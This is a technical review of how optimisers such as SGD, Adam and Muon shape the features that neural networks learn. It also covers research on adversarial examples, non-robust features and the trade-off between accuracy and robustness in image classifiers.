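| Optimiser | Matrix subtracted | Step in the strong direction | Step in the weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | 10 | 1 |
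| Adam | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 | 1 |

Adam's first step has no component in the weak direction, because all four entries of the gradient are positive. If the gradient were diagonal, with entries 10 and 1, Adam would take the same step as Muon. Adam therefore helps a weak feature mainly when that feature has its own weights, whereas Muon equalises the directions however they are spread across the weights.

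### Learning strong and weak features together

Gradient descent on a two-layer linear network learns strong components before weak ones. The simplified Muon removes this order by taking equal steps. When it takes infinitely small steps from weights near zero, every component's weights in both layers grow at the same constant rate. After time $t$ each weight equals $t$, so each component's learned strength is $t^2$ until it reaches its final value $s$. *To Use or not to Use Muon* proves this.

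In the earlier example with components of strength 4 and 1, gradient flow had barely started learning the weaker component when it finished the stronger. Under the simplified Muon, the network has learned both components up to strength 1 at time 1, so the weaker is complete and the stronger is a quarter done. The stronger finishes at time 2. Both methods end at the same function in this linear network. In a non-linear network with many ways to fit the data, the order of learning can affect which solution training reaches.

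### Adam when the misleading feature is strong

*The Rich and the Simple* compares Adam with gradient descent on data with one negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. A vertical boundary separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster. The paper proves that gradient flow aligns every hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network with the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. SignGD instead turns the units for the positive class diagonally up or down, so the boundary bends.

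The proof that the bent boundary makes fewer errors compares the rule "positive if $x_1 > 0$" with "positive if $3x_1 + |x_2| > 0$". The first rule misclassifies a positive example at $(-0.05, 0.3)$, which the second classifies correctly with a score of 0.15. The theorems about training assume unlimited data and a simplified loss. In simulations, Adam's test accuracy was 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than that of gradient descent. Most of these simulations used full batches, so the difference doesn't depend on batch noise.

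The gap can be much larger when the data contain a misleading cue. In one test, a two-layer network learned to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2 in images with a small patch that was red or green depending on the class. When the colours were swapped, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. The first row uses images that each join a digit and a vehicle, like those of Shah and colleagues. The language model BERT classifies whether two sentences contradict each other (MultiNLI) and whether a comment is toxic (CivilComments).

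| Data and network | Misleading feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined images, ResNet-18 | Digit, correct in 95% of training images | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 3.2 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Background | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| Celebrity photographs, ResNet-50 | Gender | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI, BERT | Negation words | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments, BERT | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

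The differences on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs are within the variation between runs. Adam also had a tuning advantage on these datasets, since the researchers tried four settings for it but took SGD's from earlier work. On the language tasks, they tried four settings for each optimiser, but SGD's four all used the same learning rate. SGD often trains transformers poorly, so part of the gap on the language tasks may come from poor optimisation in general.

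Even with Adam, the network correctly classified only 14% of the worst group of joined images. Retraining just the last layer on balanced data raised this to 84.7%, and raised the SGD network's accuracy from 0.8% to 71.0%. Both networks had encoded much of the useful information in the photographs, but their original last layers hardly used it.

Adam also did better in a smaller experiment with a learning-rate search for each optimiser. The label depended on eight binary inputs, and another input matched the label in 90% of training examples. A three-layer network reached 89.6% test accuracy with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. Adam's advantage depended heavily on the initialisation. With other starting weights, SGD reached 95% to 96% and Adam 97% to 98%.

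### When the misleading feature is weak

*To Use or not to Use Muon* describes a task in which SGD can do better. Each training image contains a handwritten digit and one lit pixel whose position also gives the class. The researchers trained a small network with two convolutional layers for ten passes, choosing each optimiser's best learning rate from several runs. They tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit.

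The SGD-trained network relied on the digit alone for longer. At the end of training, it followed the digit more often than the pixel when the two cues conflicted, while the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often. SGD's bias towards the digit remained stable over 100 passes. Both networks encoded both cues, since a linear classifier could recover them from the last hidden layer, but the optimiser changed how much the network used each one.

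When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed. The theory for linear networks suggests that this happens because gradient descent learns the stronger cue first (the digit when the pixel is faint, the pixel when it is bright enough), while Muon learns both from the start.

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature, and the pixel's brightness doesn't change that number. In this experiment, then, the relative strength of the features predicts SGD's choice better than their definition does.

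The brightness comparison uses the highest accuracy each network reached on digit-only images at any point in training. A developer without such images would not know when to stop training, so these peaks overstate what either optimiser would achieve in practice. Adam also did worse than SGD in some of these tests, so its advantage on the kind of task described in the previous section is not general.

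### Finding a rule that several tasks share

Learning strong directions first can also help a network find a shared rule. In a second task from *To Use or not to Use Muon*, a linear network received one of four numbers from one of seven sources and had to produce the matching pattern at one of seven outputs. Each source encoded the numbers differently, but all signals passed through the same hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-output pairs.

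Both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted the 14 pairings, but only SGD produced the right patterns for the unseen ones. SGD's hidden layer used about four directions, the number the task needs, and the simplified Muon's used many more.

SGD's advantage comes from how gradients add up. Suppose each of 14 pairings contributes one unit of gradient to a shared rule and one unit to a rule that works only for that pairing. The shared rule gets 14 units and each separate rule gets one, so SGD learns the shared rule much faster. Muon makes the steps equal, so it doesn't learn the shared rule faster than the others.

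The same paper reports a similar result for a small transformer that learned to count round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. On held-out steps of −2, the SGD-trained network did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while networks trained with Muon or Adam failed. But SGD's advantage disappeared with the standard classification loss, normalised activations, the usual non-linear layers between the attention layers, or smaller attention heads. Most language models have the first three, so the result may not apply to them.

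### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

Larger experiments give more favourable results for Muon. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used each of the three optimisers to train two image classifiers on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 (11 million weights, 100 passes through the data) and the vision transformer ViT-S (22 million weights, 300 passes). They also trained language models with 124 million and 354 million weights, using only Adam and Muon. They tuned the learning rate and its schedule separately for each optimiser, with the same search procedure.

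Muon had the best average score on corrupted inputs for all four networks. The images had 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and bad weather, and the text had typing errors. On ResNet-18, Muon was slightly behind SGD for blur and digital distortions. SGD beat Adam on ResNet-18 but lost to it on ViT-S, so the ranking also depends on the architecture. These are raw scores, so some of Muon's lead may come from higher overall accuracy rather than effective robustness.

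To test transfer, Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained a linear classifier on their features to recognise satellite scenes, foods, flowers and cars. The networks trained with Muon matched or beat those trained with the other optimisers in all eight combinations of network and task. The language models trained with Muon also predicted text better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions. All the language models were fine-tuned with Adam.

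One possible reason is that the features learned with Muon use more directions. Effective rank measures this by converting the squared singular values to shares of their total and taking the exponential of the shares' entropy. Singular values of 10 and 1 give an effective rank of about 1.06, and two equal values give 2. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, the effective rank was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. But the ViT-S trained with Adam was more robust to corruption than the one trained with SGD, despite its lower effective rank, so this measure does not fully explain robustness.

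Ruan and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier whose classes form groups, as breeds form the group "dog". Each input has one component for its group and another for its class. With eight classes per group and components of equal strength, the first step of gradient descent changes the scores that separate groups nine times as much as those that separate classes within a group. For Muon the ratio is three. The highest-scoring wrong class for a beagle is usually another breed of dog, so a larger share of Muon's progress goes towards the score difference that determines the margin.

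They prove that, with many groups and classes, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam at any given training loss, and a larger one than gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small. In the last layer of ViT-S, the average margins on corrupted images were 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. These margins are differences between scores, not input margins, so they do not show that Muon's network is harder to attack.

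### Why the rankings differ

These results are compatible if robustness is more than one property. Noise or blur damages some features without consistently pointing to a wrong class, so a network that uses many features can probably still rely on the undamaged ones. In the conflicting-pixel test, the added feature points to a wrong class, so using it causes errors. The routing task tests whether a network has found a rule that applies beyond the pairings it has seen. Using many directions may help with corruption but be a disadvantage in the other two tests.

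When the test involves a misleading feature, whether SGD or Adam does better depends mostly on the relative strengths of the features. On the joined images, the digit was the easier cue and SGD relied on it almost completely, so Adam's greater use of the photograph helped. With a faint pixel, the useful digit was the stronger cue, and SGD's delay in learning the pixel helped. Which optimiser handles noise better may also vary. According to *The Rich and the Simple*, Ma and colleagues showed in 2023 that Adam can be more or less robust than gradient descent, depending on whether the noise affects high or low frequencies.

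These comparisons hold the architecture, data and loss fixed, so the larger differences between better-tuned optimisers are good evidence that the optimiser affects which features a network relies on. But each optimiser needs its own learning rate, so small differences may come from tuning. The cycle task also shows that changing the architecture or the loss can remove the optimiser's effect.

### Worst-case perturbations

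For linear classifiers, Adam can make one common kind of attack easier. *The Rich and the Simple* cites a theorem showing that, on separable data, Adam favours the weights whose largest entry is smallest, while gradient descent favours the shortest weight vector. For the earlier positive example at $(2, 1)$, Adam's weights are $(1/3, 1/3)$ and gradient descent's are $(0.4, 0.2)$. Adam's are equal because its updates do not reflect that the first input number is twice the second.

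Whether Adam or gradient descent gives the more robust classifier depends on how the attacker is limited. If the limit applies to each input number separately, the attacker must change each number by 1.5 to reach the boundary of Adam's classifier and by 1.67 to reach the boundary of gradient descent's. If the limit applies to the sum of the changes, the attacker needs a total of 3 for Adam's classifier and 2.5 for gradient descent's.

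Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, suggest that Muon could stabilise training on attacked images because it limits the size of each step in every direction. With weight decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and adds a matrix of norm at most $\eta$. A weight matrix whose norm starts below $1/\lambda$ therefore stays below it. But they used $\lambda = 0.0005$, which gives a limit of 2,000 for each layer and 4 million for the product of two layers. These limits are far too loose to guarantee robustness, and they do not claim such a guarantee.

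The experiments compare SGD, Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Every network was trained adversarially for 100 passes over CIFAR-10. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Each figure is for the checkpoint that was most accurate under attack on a small validation set.

| Network | Weights | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
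|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 78.6% / 45.8% | 65.2% / 39.6% | 78.0% / 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 80.0% / 44.1% | 69.9% / 42.5% | 83.2% / 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 193 million | 76.0% / 41.1% | 73.4% / 42.6% | 82.1% / 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 64.7% / 31.0% | 17.9% / 12.1% | 60.7% / 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 70.2% / 34.3% | 17.0% / 12.9% | 60.4% / 31.8% |

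Muon did best on the two wide convolutional networks, while SGD did best on the smallest convolutional network and both transformers. AdamW almost failed to train the transformers, even with a learning rate of 0.00005 on ViT-L, well below the standard 0.001. Its low scores may therefore reflect unsuitable settings more than a general weakness.

The ranking also depended on the attack. On WideResNet-34-10, Muon's network was 2.6 points more accurate than SGD's under the attack used in training. Under an attack that instead limited the total change across the image, accuracy fell to 4.9% for Muon and 8.0% for SGD.

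Yan and colleagues also ran a pilot on ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 against two kinds of attack and testing it on 2,000 validation images. The network trained with SGD classified 20.2% of the images correctly under both attacks, compared with 16.2% for Muon and 2.5% for AdamW. SGD started with a learning rate of 1.0, while the other two needed 0.0001. The researchers caution that Muon may need more tuning at this scale, so the pilot does not show which optimiser is better.

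The Adam-trained network in the earlier comparison with sharpness-aware minimisation lost nearly all its accuracy under a weak attack, which is direct evidence that switching to Adam is not enough to make a network robust. The evidence for Muon is indirect, because the networks that Yan and colleagues attacked had also had adversarial training. The accuracy of the best Muon network in the table still fell from 83.2% to 46.7% under attack, so Muon alone is unlikely to remove the weakness.

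## Predictive features that small perturbations can reverse

Changing the optimiser does not seem to be enough to make a network robust to small perturbations, so part of the cause may lie in the data. If photographs contain faint patterns that help predict their labels, a network trained only for accuracy should use them, whether or not people can see them. An attacker can then change the network's answer by reversing the patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that the same features make a network both accurate on new images and easy to fool.

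### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still agrees after the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

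$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

The ordinary training loss is computed only on unperturbed inputs, so it does not favour a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one. People choose the perturbations in $\Delta$, usually ones too small for them to notice.

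### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes the distribution mentioned earlier, in which most of the predictive information is non-robust. Suppose each input has 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with mean $0.02y$ and variance 1. The sign of one feature matches the label $y$ only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

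If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.04 against the label, the average has mean $-0.02y$ and accuracy falls to 2.3%. Each shift is tiny compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but the shifts add up across features, as in the earlier calculation for a CIFAR-10 image.

We can now add one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Reversing its sign takes a change of more than 1, at least 25 times the attacker's limit, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

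The two cues are almost equally useful by the definitions above. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.89, but the attack reduces it to −0.89. The strong feature's usefulness falls only from 0.90 to 0.86.

### Why accuracy costs robustness on these data

The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they normally have in the other class. Suppose the strong feature indicates $+1$ and the weak features look like those of class $-1$. The input could be an ordinary member of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong, or an attacked member of class $+1$ whose strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart, so any answer that is correct in one is wrong in the other.

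A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is wrong on 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5%, so the classifier can follow it in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, the strong feature is right on 95% of inputs, and the classifier will again follow it at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most $0.2 \times 95\% = 19\%$. The other 5% of attacked inputs do not raise this limit, because a classifier that got them right would make too many errors on ordinary inputs.

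If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's expected risk is $R(f)$, the general limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved is

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,R(f)$$

The table applies the example's numbers to three classifiers. The last one weighs the two kinds of evidence in the way that maximises ordinary accuracy.

| Features used | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
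|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both | 99.2% | 9.8% |

The limit holds for every classifier, so neither more data nor a better optimiser can avoid it. The training objective determines which side of the trade-off the classifier ends up on. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features are slightly more predictive, a linear classifier trained for ordinary accuracy correctly classifies more than 99% of ordinary inputs but less than 1% of attacked ones. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and has accuracy $p$ on both kinds of input.

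The evidence is mixed on whether photographs resemble these data. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when they were plentiful. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that, among 18 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to misclassify images after smaller perturbations. Both findings fit the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in CIFAR-10, and their results suggest that an accurate and robust classifier exists for that dataset. The loss of accuracy there may therefore come from the training methods rather than the data.

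### Training on images without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the brittleness, ordinary training on images without them should give a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in five steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
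3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values in the robust network's last hidden layer as the original image does.
4. Give the result the original image's label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on ordinary test images.

The starting image is random, so features that the robust network does not use should be unrelated to the new label. The control repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in the first step.

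| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. This is strong evidence that the data contribute to brittleness, although adversarial training did much better.

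The improvement shrinks under other attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the robust images and attacked a network trained on them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Accuracy was 12.4% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.016. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports another replication, in which accuracy was 2.0% at the usual limit of 0.031, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

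Crawford and colleagues suggest that the procedure does not fully remove non-robust features. A robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones, and a network given ordinary training on the new images can learn the individual non-robust features without learning the combination.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The other main experiment tests whether a network can learn to recognise ordinary images from non-robust features alone. Its steps are:

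1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list. Under the fixed rule, every cat's target is "deer".
3. Perturb the image, by a length of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the image with the target class, although to a person it still looks like a cat.
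5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The result for the fixed rule is more striking because everything visible about a cat in those training images predicts "deer", so a network that relied on visible features would call an ordinary cat a deer. A network that recognises it as a cat must have learned from the perturbations that pushed pictures of birds towards "cat", and those perturbations must resemble something in real pictures of cats.

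The result for random targets is less clear, because a perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the target label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but a perturbation that moves the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label restores a small correlation. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier that used only ten robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the images with random targets, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on those with the fixed rule. Leaked robust features therefore cannot explain the fixed-rule result.

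Eric Wallace suggested another possibility, that the new network merely copies the one used to make the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It may well copy features, as their explanation predicts.

The experiment also makes up for a weakness in the formal definition. If $s$ is a robust feature and $n$ is a direction in which real images never vary, then $f = s + 100n$ equals $s on real images, so it is useful. But moving an image by 0.02 along $n$ changes $f$ by 2, which can reverse it, so the definition counts $f$ as non-robust even though all its useful information is in $s$. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that the definition allows such combinations. However, the network trained under the fixed rule did learn something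 that helped on real images, which it could not have done if attacks only reversed useless parts like $n$.

### Attacks that reverse no useful feature

Other perturbations do exploit peculiarities of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a ResNet-18 while requiring that ten separately trained copies still give the right answer. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but had the same effect on a newly trained copy only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. These perturbations also contained nothing useful for a network to learn. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for standard perturbations.

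He also showed that a network can become brittle on data without any fragile cue. The network had to tell nearly white squares from nearly black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. If white is 1 and black is −1, a simple classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 examples until it fitted 99.9% of them, and a change of 0.01 then made it fail on almost all test images. It was still robust after one pass through the data, but became brittle as it fitted the wrong labels.

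Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the quirks of individual networks would not be enough.

How common each kind is depends on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues measured how much an attack on one network changed the outputs of four other copies, and divided that change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' outputs as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it affected only the network under attack. With a limit of 0.004 on the change to each pixel value, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. With a limit of 0.031, only 0.2% did. These figures describe the perturbations that a standard attack finds, not all those that exist, since Nakkiran's attack also used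 a limit of 0.031.

The same measure casts doubt on Zhang, He and colleagues' suggestion that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improves robustness by shifting weight towards features that are harder to reverse. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, SAM reduced the 64% share to 28%. However, manipulating features that the copies shared took an average change in pixel values of 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. SAM seems to remove peculiarities of individual networks while leaving non-robust features as fragile as before.

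Separately trained copies share an architecture, a loss and an optimiser as well as their data. If the training procedure produced the same flaw in every copy, this measure would wrongly count it as a feature of the data.

### Whether other learning methods find these features useful

A feature that predicts labels may be of little use to a network that learns without them. Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that carried mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from images alone: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31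 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods.

They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and not "real" features. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. They extracted the features from a network trained to predict labels, so other methods could be expected to use them less. Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires only that a feature predict real labels, and a feature can do that without helping to fill in a hidden patch. The result suggests that the training objective helps determine which fragile features a network learns.

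Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which ordinary networks do worse than robust ones, and attributes the errors to non-robust features. The example with 10,000 weak features shows how this can happen. The average of the weak features is wrong on 2.3% of unaltered inputs, and the strong feature is right on 95% of the inputs that the average gets wrong.

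### Non-robust and spurious features

A feature is spurious if it stops predicting the label in a new setting, and non-robust if a small perturbation to the input can reverse it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points out that training for accuracy rewards every predictive correlation, including unstable ones. Such training can therefore make a network rely on both spurious and non-robust features, though a feature can have either property without the other.

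The surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs is spurious but robust, since no imperceptible change will erase it.

A non-robust feature can still be valid. Suppose a disease slightly brightens thousands of points in a scan, in every patient and at every hospital. The average brightness of those points would be a sound basis for diagnosis, but an attacker could reverse it as in the example above. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that fragile, predictive features are common in medical images. Testing on scans from new hospitals would help show which of these features come from the disease and which from the equipment.

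Making a classifier robust to small perturbations can also make it more dependent on a single feature. In the example, adversarial training discards the weak features and leaves only the strong one. If the strong feature were ink, the classifier would resist small perturbations but fail if the ink were removed.

### What the data leave for the optimiser to explain

On data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, every highly accurate classifier is brittle, so the choice of optimiser explains little of the brittleness. The data also help to explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the intuition that gradient descent stops at the first solution it finds, which is likely to have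 odd quirks on unfamiliar inputs. Random quirks should differ between networks, so this intuition does not readily explain why attacks transfer.

Engstrom and colleagues also argue that SGD cannot be the whole cause, because it produced a much more robust network when only the training images changed. This result refutes the claim that SGD leads to brittle networks on every dataset, but SGD may still contribute to brittleness on ordinary photographs. The 2.0% accuracy in the later replication makes the counterexample less convincing for larger perturbations.

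When two cues both predict the training labels, which one a classifier follows depends partly on the learner. In the fixed-rule experiment, the two cues are the visible content and the perturbation. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard attacks that limited the perturbation's total length. The new network gave 33.2% of test images their true label, as expected if it had learned from the perturbations, and 27.3% the label that the visible content had predicted in training. When the attacks instead limited the change to each pixel, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. A different learner, which copied the label of the nearest training image, would probably follow the visible content almost every time, because the perturbations are small compared with the distance between two photographs.

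The data alone also cannot explain the black and white squares, where the network learned a robust solution and then lost it by fitting the wrong labels. Nakkiran trained that network with Adam, so the effect is not specific to SGD. Gradient flow also misses robust solutions that provably exist on clustered data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) investigates whether the cause lies in how networks store features.

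Researchers could separate the data's contribution from that of training by testing perturbations made for gradient-trained networks on an equally accurate classifier trained without gradients. If that classifier also misclassified the perturbed inputs, the fragile features would very likely come from the data. If the perturbations had no effect, and the two classifiers had the same architecture, gradient-based training would be the more likely source of the weakness the networks share. This test is not feasible for photographs because nobody has a gradient-free way to train such a network to comparable accuracy.

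## What robustness costs in data, parameters and training

Training on worst-case inputs makes networks much more robust, but it needs more computation and data than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some of these drawbacks do not depend on the optimiser. In high dimensions, even if a network misclassifies very few inputs, most inputs can be close to one that it misclassifies. In some settings, any learning method needs more examples, or a larger network, to be robust than to be accurate. A network that meets these minimum requirements can still be brittle.

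### Why errors under noise imply errors nearby

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose we add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. The squared length of the noise averages $150{,}528 \times 0.1^2$, so its typical length is $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 38.8$. If a network misclassifies 1% of these noisy copies and its decision boundary is flat near the photograph, the nearest error is only about 0.23 away from the photograph, much closer than a typical noisy copy. This follows from an argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

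Let $r$ be the distance from the photograph to the boundary, and let $u$ be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. A noisy copy crosses the boundary if the noise moves it by more than $r$ along $u$. Movement along any single direction is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, however many dimensions there are. The share of noisy copies on the wrong side is therefore

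$$\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For $\mu = 0.01$, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is about −2.33, which gives $r \approx 0.23$. The noise is about 167 times as long as this because nearly all of its length lies in directions that do not lead to the boundary. For CIFAR-10 images, with their 3,072 numbers, the same noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the boundary.

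Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. The distance to that error was close to the prediction for most images, but the prediction can be far off for individual images. For one panda photograph, an attack aimed at the class "miniature poodle" found an error at a distance of 0.189, against a prediction of 0.246, but an attack that accepted any wrong class found one at 0.024.

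A related theorem holds without any assumption about the boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies rather than the original photograph. For any classifier whose error rate $\mu$ under the noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. To double this limit from 0.23 to 0.47 at the same noise level, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million.

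Such low error rates are hard to reach. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of standard deviation 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The argument explains why errors are close to images, given that networks make mistakes under noise, but not why networks make those mistakes.

### Two spheres and an almost perfect classifier

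Rare errors can be close to ordinary inputs even without added noise. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, with every input exactly on one of them. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

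Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the geometry. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. Three quite different networks came close to the limit, so their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

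A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost always right with a badly wrong boundary. After a suitable rotation of the input, this network assigns a point $z$ to the inner sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

The classifier is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Suppose instead that half of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, so the sum is close to 0.8 and the answer is correct. An error requires three-quarters of the squared length to fall in the first group, and the chance of that is far less than one in a billion. But an attacker can reach an error from a typical point with a step of length 0.26.

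This network ended up with most of its coefficients outside the correct range when it was trained on a million examples, but it found a perfect solution when it had unlimited fresh examples. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started it from coefficients that made it perfectly robust. Further training on the average loss moved it away from that solution. The average loss on new data fell, but after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again.

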